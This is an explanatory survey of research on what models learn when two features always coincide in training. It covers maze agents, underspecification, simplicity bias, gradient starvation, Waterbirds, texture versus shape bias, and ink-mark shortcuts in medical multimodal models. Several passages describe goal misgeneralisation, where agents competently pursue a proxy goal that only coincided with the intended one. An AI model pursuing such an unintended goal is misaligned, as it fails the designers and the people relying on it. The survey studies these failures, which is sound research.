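# What models learn when two features always coincide in training and later separate

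## What training leaves undecided when two features always occur together

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples rather than from written rules. If two properties always occur together in those examples, a model that responds to one and a model that responds to the other will do equally well in training, and their behavior there can't distinguish them. The difference appears only when an input has one property without the other. Researchers have studied this in image classifiers, agents that play simple games, and language models. They are interested partly because a medical classifier that relies on the wrong property can fail when a clinic buys a new camera, and partly because of the AI safety concern that a system could stay fully competent but use its competence for something its designers did not want.

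Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, built a minimal version of this problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts by trial and error and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Their agents moved around eight-by-eight mazes, which they saw only as coloured images. One agent received +1 for reaching a red cross and lost 0.1 for every other move. The maze changed between episodes, but the object was always a red cross. Suppose that agent is then placed in a maze with a black cross and a red ring. Going to crosses and going to red things had earned exactly the same reward in every training episode, so the agent's training gives no basis for choosing between the two objects.

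Redness and cross shape are *features*, properties of the input that a model could respond to. Here they are *coinciding features*, because training never presented one without the other. A *concept* is a feature that the model represents internally and can use separately from others. An agent that reliably finds red crosses need not have a concept of red, since a single detector for the combination would be enough. The *criterion* is the rule over features that the agent's behaviour actually follows, which may differ from the rule its designers intended. The maze with the black cross and the red ring is a *separating case*, because the two features belong to different objects and the agent's choice shows which feature it follows.

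If the designers wanted crosses, shape is the *intended feature* and colour is a *proxy* that coincided with it in training. The link between redness and reward is then a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but not in general. If the designers had wanted red things, colour would be the intended feature and shape the proxy, but the training data would be the same.

The move from red crosses to black ones is also a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in training and those the model meets later. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and answers changes. The black cross is formally a case of covariate shift, but the answer that stays the same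 is the one the designers wanted. The training data contained no black crosses, so it gave no answer for them.

Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first. They turned the counts into a score for every object and averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained the same way on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Each agent came from a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), so the results show that either feature can become the preferred one, but they are weak evidence about crosses and diamonds in particular.

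### The rules that fit the data

Suppose objects vary in two yes-or-no features, A for "is a cross" and B for "is red", which gives four combinations. Training includes only objects with both features, where the right answer is "go", and objects with neither, where it is "ignore". A rule has to give one of these answers for each combination, so there are sixteen possible rules. Training fixes two of the four answers, which leaves four rules that fit the training data.

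| Rule | Both (in training) | Neither (in training) | A only: black cross | B only: red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | ignore | go | ignore |
| B | go | ignore | ignore | go |
| A and B | go | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| A or B | go | ignore | go | go |

The two right-hand columns list every possible pair of answers once. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show how a model will answer on the unseen combinations, and training on a million more red crosses wouldn't change that. The *criterion* is *underdetermined*, meaning that several criteria fit the data equally well. The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of features that always coincide, from 64 with three features to 16,384 with four.

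Brown and Young's simplest mazes excluded even fewer rules than the table does, because they held no object besides the goal. With no "neither" objects in training, "go to any object" also fits, as do three more rules. The agents mostly did not follow the "any object" rule, and left most objects alone. The "A and B" rule would also show in the two-object mazes, because an agent that followed it strictly would ignore both the black cross and the red ring. Brown and Young recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

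Real networks seldom implement any of the four rules exactly. In a slightly more realistic picture, the agent has a weight for each feature, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, and goes to an object when the weights of the features present add up to more than 1. Training on red crosses then requires only that *w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> > 1. Weights of 1.2 and 0.3 give rule A, 0.6 and 0.6 give "A and B", and 1.2 and 1.2 give "A or B". The agent's choice between a black cross and a red ring depends on the difference between the weights, but training constrained only their sum. *Inductive bias* is the term for whatever leads a learning method to divide the sum one way rather than another.

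Philosophers recognized this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is observed before a certain time and is green, or is not observed by then and is blue. Every emerald observed so far therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that may be projected onto new cases and those that may not, and the observations themselves do not provide that distinction.

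### Rare exceptions, and concepts the model already has

Perfect coincidence is a limiting case. Suppose one training object in a thousand is a black cross, with the usual reward. Rules B and "A and B" get that object wrong, so the data favours A and "A or B" over them. To favour A over "A or B", training would also need a red ring without a reward. An error on one example in a thousand adds very little to the training loss, so a learning method may be slow to correct it, or may handle the exceptions individually while it keeps the proxy for everything else.

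*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results on how much a few exceptions in training help. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In a video game whose coin otherwise always lay at the end of the level, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. In a maze whose cheese always lay in the top right corner, the researchers let the cheese vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the training data already contained information that separated the cheese from the corner.

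The features a model can represent before the ambiguous training starts also matter. Brown and Young's networks began with random weights. They had no concept of shape, and they had colour only in the sense that an image arrives as separate red, green and blue channels. Such a network has to build some detector that earns the reward, and once one works there is little pressure to build another. A language model that undergoes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, may well have both concepts already, and it is then unclear which one the new behaviour will attach to. The remedies probably differ as well, because telling a model to attend to shape can only help if it has some notion of shape.

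*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's prior representations affect how it generalizes. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on statements about geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The models never received coordinates, so each had to learn its own map, and the runs differed only in random seed. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. This creates the kind of coincidence discussed here, because a model with one coherent map of the world and a model with two badly aligned maps can both fit such data.

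The median run reached an accuracy of 0.89 on new examples like those in training, and runs that never generalised did as well on these as runs that did. On examples that mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park then trained two poor models to bring their internal representations closer to those of one of the best, and their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to match the good model's *outputs* left it at 0.07. The setting is artificial, and even the best run got only half the mixed examples right, though copying representations also helped in two small public language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At least in these models, a good part of the outcome was set before fine-tuning began, in a way that no ordinary test would have detected.

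### Models with equal test scores

Machine-learning practitioners rely heavily on setting some examples aside, training a model on the rest, and scoring it on the examples it has not seen. Both sets come from the same source, so features that coincide in one also coincide in the other, and the score cannot show which feature the model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalized this criticism in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good scores on the held-out examples. They looked for differences between such models with *stress tests*, which are inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

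One example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β or *D* separately. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a β of 0.4 with five both give growth of 0.2 a day. Under the standard equations, however, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 15% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fit the model to the same early data from different starting values of *D*, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

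Deep networks behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

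Their experiment with BERT, an early language model, is closer to the red cross example than pixelation is, because pixelation does not separate two features that anyone could name. They produced 100 versions of the model that rated how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across professions, the correlation between this difference in similarity and the real share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version. The versions therefore relied on gender to very different degrees, even though their ordinary scores were nearly the same.

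D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and better-known problem, which they call structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may carry a doctor's judgement that the photograph alone does not, so the most accurate model for that training data has to use them, and every retrained copy would probably share the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, however, a sound model fits the data as well as an unsound one, and retrained copies can disagree.

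Disagreement between copies is therefore good evidence that the data left something open. Copies can also agree when the data left something open, because an inductive bias can resolve the ambiguity the same way every time, so agreement is weaker evidence that the data settled the question. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, and the preference held across several seeds, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape.

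Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that result with over a thousand agents in a simplified maze. When the choice was between a red line and the yellow gem, most of a hundred agents again chose the gem. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, and others stayed with the gem. The paper's explanation is that the networks receive yellow as signals in both the red and green channels, and each agent had come to rely more on one of the two, more or less arbitrarily. In a regression, this accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the agents' choices. It is still a reason to read the table above with caution. The experimenters thought the agents were choosing between colour and shape, but much of the choice seems to have been between two colour channels that nobody had listed as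 features.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that language models trained from different seeds drift apart during training and then slowly come back together. Larger models do so faster, and the smallest never do. But the paper measured agreement on the next word, and models can agree more on that without generalising better. Yang and Park's poor models agreed more with the good model on such predictions after training on its outputs, but generalised no better. Whether large models from different seeds agree on cases where the two features separate is mostly unknown, since hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model a hundred times.

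When the training examples don't determine which feature a model uses, other factors do. The learning method has inductive biases, including one towards whichever feature is simpler to learn. Earlier training leaves the model with concepts and habits that may favour one feature. Designers can also influence the outcome by collecting data that separates the features, stating their reasons in a prompt or in training documents, or changing the network's internals directly. If they do none of these, the model will still respond in some way to a black cross or a red ring.

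## How gradient descent divides credit between features that always co-occur

Gradient descent trains almost every neural network. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on some training examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When two features coincide perfectly, many settings of the weights bring the error to zero, and training stops at the first one it reaches. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra show which one that is.

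### The linear case

In a simple example, a model must predict a signal *s* that is either +1 or −1. It receives the signal twice, as *a*<sub>1</sub>*s* and as *a*<sub>2</sub>*s*, where *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the strengths of the two features. A strong feature makes a large difference to the input, so a colour that fills the whole image is stronger than a shape a few pixels wide. The model multiplies the two inputs by weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and adds the results. Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the squared error.

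The remaining error is *e* = 1 − (*a*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>), and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to *a*<sub>i</sub>*e*. The error is the same for both weights, so they grow in the ratio of the strengths, as *ca*<sub>1</sub> and *ca*<sub>2</sub> for some common factor *c*. Growth stops when *c*(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²) = 1. Feature *i* then contributes *a*<sub>i</sub>²/(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²) of the output. The strength is squared because it makes the weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight when the model computes its output.

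If the features have strengths 2 and 1, their weights end at 0.4 and 0.2, and they contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the output. If they later disagree, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of the stronger feature. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the contributions are about 0.55 and 0.45, so the output when they disagree is only about 0.1, but it still favours the stronger feature.

The initial weights also affect how gradient descent divides credit. The quantity *a*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> stays constant during training because the updates to its two terms cancel. If the weights start at random values, this difference keeps its random initial value. This is one reason copies of a model with different seeds can end up with different criteria.

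Strength determines the final division of credit only when the features coincide perfectly. Suppose the weaker feature is always right and the stronger one is wrong once in a thousand examples. Only one pair of weights now minimises the error, and it gives the weaker feature all the credit, whatever the strengths. Strength still affects how long training takes to reach those weights. With strengths 2 and 1, the model learns what the two features share about 1,600 times faster than it learns the difference between them, so a run that stops early will give the stronger feature close to 0.8 of the credit and the weaker one close to 0.2.

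### Overshadowing and blocking

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed nearly the same arithmetic for animal conditioning, in which a cue such as a tone comes to predict an outcome such as food or a shock. Their rule is Δ*V*<sub>i</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub>*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*), where *V*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly cue *i* predicts the outcome, *α*<sub>i</sub> is the cue's salience, *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and *λ* is the maximum prediction the outcome can support. The sum covers all the cues present, so they share one error. If *V*<sub>i</sub> is a feature's contribution to the output, gradient descent on the linear model gives exactly this rule, with salience equal to the square of the feature's strength.

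The rule accounts for *overshadowing*, in which the more salient of two cues takes most of the credit. An animal trained on a loud tone and a dim light together later responds less to the light than an animal trained on the light alone. In the linear model with strengths 2 and 1, the weaker feature by itself produces an output of 0.2, compared with 1 in a model trained only on that feature.

Learning from prediction error also explains *blocking*, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. The rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock, and then received the noise and a light together before each shock. Afterwards they showed little fear of the light, although rats that had skipped the first stage readily feared it. The noise already predicted the shock, so almost no error remained to drive learning about the light. Similarly, if the linear model has already learned to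 answer correctly from the weaker feature, adding a stronger one that always agrees changes nothing. The model can therefore continue to rely on the weaker feature because it learned that one first.

### Reliance on the simplest feature alone

A linear model shares the credit, but neural networks often give nearly all of it to one feature. Depth alone can cause this. Suppose each feature passes through its own chain of two weights, which start out small and equal. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight in its chain as a factor, so a chain grows in proportion to its current size, and the stronger feature's lead compounds. With strengths 2 and 1 and the product of each chain's weights starting at 0.001, the final shares are about 0.98 and 0.02. This result requires separate chains. A two-layer linear network with small starting weights and every unit connected to every input would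 still end near 0.8 and 0.2.

The best-known experiments on this are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. The paper defines a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly from that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

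One of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets had a single linear feature and 49 five-band features, and another had one five-band feature and 49 seven-band features. A third dataset placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Every synthetic feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled one feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label and left everything else intact. They then measured how well the network's outputs still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

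Shuffling the simplest feature dropped the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the others together left it at 1.0 and barely changed the networks' confidence. The result held for several architectures and optimisers, and even when the data contained a single linear feature and 249 complex ones. The networks could also learn the complex features. With the linear feature removed, they reached 100% accuracy from the banded ones, and one image network, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Ensembles of separately trained networks ignored the same features that single networks did, so checking whether the networks agreed would not have revealed the problem.

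Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer trained on one very specific dataset. The weight on a linear feature comes to exceed the weight on a three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a broad family of datasets whose features are independent of one another once the label is known. If one feature separates the classes with a single threshold and the rest need more complicated boundaries, the trained network depends only on the first, however many others there are. Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network whose training converges, and it does not cover deeper networks.

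The bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset from Shah and colleagues, the linear feature was uninformative for one example in ten, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while seven-band features predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached about 95% on test data and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training data, evidently because they had memorised many of the examples where the linear feature was uninformative and used the linear rule for the rest.

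### Predictivity and availability

The number of pieces in a boundary is only one thing that can make a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity* (how well it predicts the label) from its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They built data in which they could vary the two independently. Each example had two hidden values that correlated with the label. They multiplied each value by an amplification factor and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. The amplification factor corresponds to strength in the linear derivation.

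Hermann and colleagues trained deep networks on data in which a "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature matched it no more often than that. Even an optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they defined bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly. The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the larger shape was the more available feature. When the circle was four times as available as the square, an image classifier over-relied on it even though the square predicted the label better.

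Linear models showed little of this bias. In the derivation, the features always coincided, so their strength alone determined how credit was divided. Here they sometimes disagreed in training, so the data determined the best weights, and a linear model can undo a 64-fold amplification by making the corresponding weight 64 times smaller. The networks with nonlinear hidden units did not fully undo it, so availability affected them even when the training data distinguished the features.

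Hermann and colleagues' mathematical argument is harder to reconcile with the derivation. They analysed very wide two-layer networks and treated each class as a tight cluster, a limit in which the two features coincide. When the features are equally predictive, their linear network learns a function that gives them shares of exactly *a*<sub>i</sub>²/(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>²), as above. The network still counts as unbiased under their theorem, which measures how the *shape* of the learned function responds to a small change in a feature's availability. A linear network can learn only one shape from such data, so that shape does not change. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, mixes two shapes, and the mix responds more to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and class separation.

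By that formula, if one feature is right 90% of the time and a second is twice as available, the second keeps the advantage until its own predictivity falls to about 74%. But the effect appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, and the proof uses an approximation to the ReLU network, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### Gradient starvation

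Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss whose gradient on each example is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. In a two-class problem, that probability starts at about 50%. Once one feature has brought it down to 1%, any other feature learns from that example at a fiftieth of the original rate. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this *gradient starvation* in 2018, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a formal theory of it in 2021. It resembles blocking within a single training run, because the faster feature removes the error that the slower one would have learned from.

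Under cross-entropy, the error never reaches zero, so the slower feature keeps gaining, but more and more slowly. For two linear features that coincide perfectly, the shares are still 0.8 and 0.2, because both features learn from the same shrinking error throughout. Gradient starvation matters more when one feature needs a detector that the network builds gradually, since little gradient may remain by the time the detector works. Starvation is an incomplete explanation. Hermann and colleagues point out that the 2021 theory's measure of a feature's strength combines predictivity with availability, and Morwani and colleagues find the theory's conditions hard to interpret.

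### Learning speed and the kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains the same preference through the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays almost fixed during training. Learning then splits into independent patterns of output across the inputs, called eigenfunctions. The eigenvalue of each eigenfunction sets how fast the network learns it. In the two-feature linear model, the signal that the features share has eigenvalue *a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>². If the features always coincide, the difference between them has eigenvalue zero, so the model never learns it.

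Lim and colleagues worked out a linear case in which most examples contain the shortcut and a minority do not. Patterns shared by more examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. These patterns also keep more influence after training converges, provided the examples within each group are scattered. Suppose 90% of the examples lie along a shortcut direction and 10% along another, with group centres one unit from the origin. If the variance within groups is 0.5, their formula gives final weights of about 0.64 and 0.17. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance almost disappears. With more scatter, a large weight adds more noise to the output, and fitting a small group reduces the error too little to offset that noise.

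This result is relevant to a rival explanation, that models favour the shortcut because cross-entropy training tends to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. A known remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues showed that as this penalty grows, the linear solution approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the shortcut, so margin maximisation cannot be the whole cause.

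They also tested a pretrained image network on two photographic datasets. The labels the network tended to learn matched the fast-learning patterns better than the true labels did. However, the researchers identified those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the match does not show that they could have predicted which shortcut the network would find.

### When more data changes the feature

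Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from the idea that a good model gives a short description of the data. The full description consists of the model itself plus whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels from the model's predictions. A simple rule costs few bits to state but may leave more to correct in each example. The cost of the model is paid once, while the cost of corrections grows with the number of examples. A more complex rule becomes worthwhile at

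*N* = (extra bits to state the rule) / (bits saved per example).

If a rule based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to state than one based on colour but saves 0.1 bit per example, a model should switch from colour to shape at 20,000 examples. If shape and colour always coincide, shape saves nothing, so the model should keep using colour however much more of the same data it sees. Similarly, a million more red crosses would not rule out any of the four rules in the earlier table.

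More data can move a network towards the intended feature or away from it. Marty and colleagues tested both on images of handwritten digits, where the label depended on whether the digit was small or large. In one set-up, colour was an easy cue but less reliable than shape, and networks switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the other, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. These networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. The first switch took less data when the colour cue was noisier, and the second took more when there were more watermarks. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

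The agreement is impressive, but the prediction relies on measurements from trained networks as well as on the data. To estimate how many bits each rule requires, the researchers trained networks on each feature separately and added up the excess error before the networks learned it. The theory then uses how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict which one they will use when both are available. It also assumes that a model uses one feature or the other, whereas the trained networks switched gradually.

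The compression account may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a feature that was 95% accurate when perfectly accurate ones were present. The linear feature left only one example in ten undecided, so switching to the banded features would have saved only about 0.1 bit per example. A dataset can be large enough for a network to learn the banded features when nothing else predicts the label, but too small for that saving to add up to the bits needed to describe them.

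### Learning rates and batch sizes

The settings of gradient descent can also affect which feature a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate, which is the size of each step, made networks rely more on the intended feature, as long as training remained stable. One of their datasets paired a dim digit that determined the label with a bright digit that usually agreed with the label. The effect appeared across several architectures and datasets, and it generally matched or exceeded the effect of varying batch size, momentum or regularisation.

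The explanation depends on exceptions in the training data. The network learns the proxy first and gets the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes its logits grow quickly, so these errors become very confident, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose one example in forty is an exception. If the network's logits favour the proxy's answer by 2, the exceptions account for about 30% of the total loss. If they favour it by 8, the share is 99.8%. The exceptions then dominate the gradient, which makes the network rely less on the proxy.

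In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, 2.5% to 10% of the examples in the synthetic and semi-synthetic training sets were exceptions to the coincidence. If the coincidence were perfect, there would be no confident errors to correct, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a large learning rate to help.

Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings on their noisy dataset, and the networks still relied on the linear feature. The two findings may be compatible, because the linear feature in that dataset was close to zero on the difficult examples. A network that relied on it would have been unsure about those examples rather than confidently wrong.

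Batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, may have a similar effect. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model the training examples as players whose gradients reinforce either a shortcut or a core feature. In their analysis, steps that use the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced bias towards the shortcut, while random noise in the images increased it. They assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, so their theory doesn't cover the earlier stage, when it might form only one.

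### Feature direction and architecture

Simplicity does not always determine which features a network learns. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, found that ResNet-18, an image network, usually failed to learn to separate two concentric circles lying in a randomly chosen plane of the input space. A fully connected network with one hidden layer could learn the task in any plane if it was wide enough. To describe the difference, they measured the input directions to which an untrained network's output is most sensitive, averaged over many random initialisations. By this measure, fully connected networks are equally sensitive to all directions before training, but convolution and pooling make a network much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

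They then tested this preference against simplicity bias. Either of two features was enough to classify their data, a linear one that needed only a straight boundary and a circular one that needed a circular boundary. They kept the circular feature in directions to which the architecture was sensitive and varied the direction of the linear one. When both features lay in sensitive directions, the networks used the linear feature and performed at chance on the circular one, as simplicity bias predicts. As the linear feature moved into less sensitive directions, the networks came to rely on the circular feature instead.

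Movahedi and colleagues derived their account only for the very start of training in simple networks. Its extension to the rest of training is a conjecture that their experiments support. For their tests on photographs, they removed the normalisation layers that such networks normally include. Even so, the result means that no ranking of features by simplicity can hold for every network. Given the same pair of coinciding features, a fully connected network can come to rely on one and a convolutional network on the other. One practical advantage of sensitivity at initialisation is that researchers can measure it before they know which feature the network will rely on.

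## What image classifiers do when the features separate

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known test of which coinciding feature an image classifier relies on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the bird is the intended feature and the background is the proxy. The test set contains far more waterbirds on land and landbirds on water (*ExMap*, 2024, lists the group sizes).

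| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | A rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | right |

Sagawa and colleagues weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training set. By that measure, a classifier that ignored the bird would score 95%, even though it would get every case where the features separate wrong. So they also report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

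Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, its average accuracy was 93.8% but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so it was following something close to the pure background rule. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Average accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, although the model's criterion had changed a great deal. By then the model also classified every training image correctly, including the 240 exceptions. It had apparently memorised many of these, since it still misclassified 40% of new images from the worst group.

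### Texture against shape

Ordinary photographs contain similar coincidences that nobody designed. For example, a cat's outline nearly always comes with cat fur. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface texture of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified these images by shape, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture.

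*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a shape bias of 21.4% for a standard ResNet-50, meaning that the network followed shape on about a fifth of the images whose shape and texture conflicted. The same architecture reached 81.4% after training on repainted ImageNet pictures, in which texture no longer indicated the label. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the standard network. Texture is useful for classifying ordinary photographs, so a network that stops relying on it loses some accuracy.

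Some later models favor shape more strongly, as people do. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for their largest model, against about 96% for humans. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. These models often followed shape more than the image encoders inside them did, though none matched people. Both results predate the systems of 2026, which may differ. The results show that neural networks don't always prefer texture. However, the newer models differ from ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these increased the shape bias.

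### Medical shortcuts in multimodal models

The skin-cancer classifier described earlier relied on ink marks. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in OpenFlamingo, a family of openly available models that accept images and text. They asked the models whether skin lesions were benign or malignant and looked for the visual features that influenced the answers.

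The researchers first used a separate image-and-text model to score each picture against as many as 20,000 words. For each word, they used linear regression to find the direction in OpenFlamingo's activations that best tracked those scores. They then calculated how a small move along that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant". Two of the concepts that most increased this probability were labeled "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin). The pictures that activated them most strongly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy.

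Janizek and colleagues tested this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of skin with no lesion. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct more likely to answer "malignant" for both light and dark skin. When the prompt also included labelled example cases, the dots had this effect only on dark skin. The model's weights did not change, so its criterion depended partly on the prompt. The researchers suggest that ink marks may have been distributed differently among the light-skinned and dark-skinned examples, but did not test this. A second model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp than when it was plain skin.

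The dots experiment is good evidence that ink influences the output. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis because the pictures contained no lesions. It also doesn't show how often ink would change the output for a real lesion. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to commercial systems.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a strong reason to distrust heat maps, which mark the most important pixels in an image, as a way to find such shortcuts. They trained some networks to tell cats from dogs on images where a translucent watermark covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. For other networks, the watermark was equally common on both animals or absent. The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark, because their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect)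 when it no longer tracked the animal.

Five popular heat-map methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. A heat map that highlights an ink mark is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses the mark.

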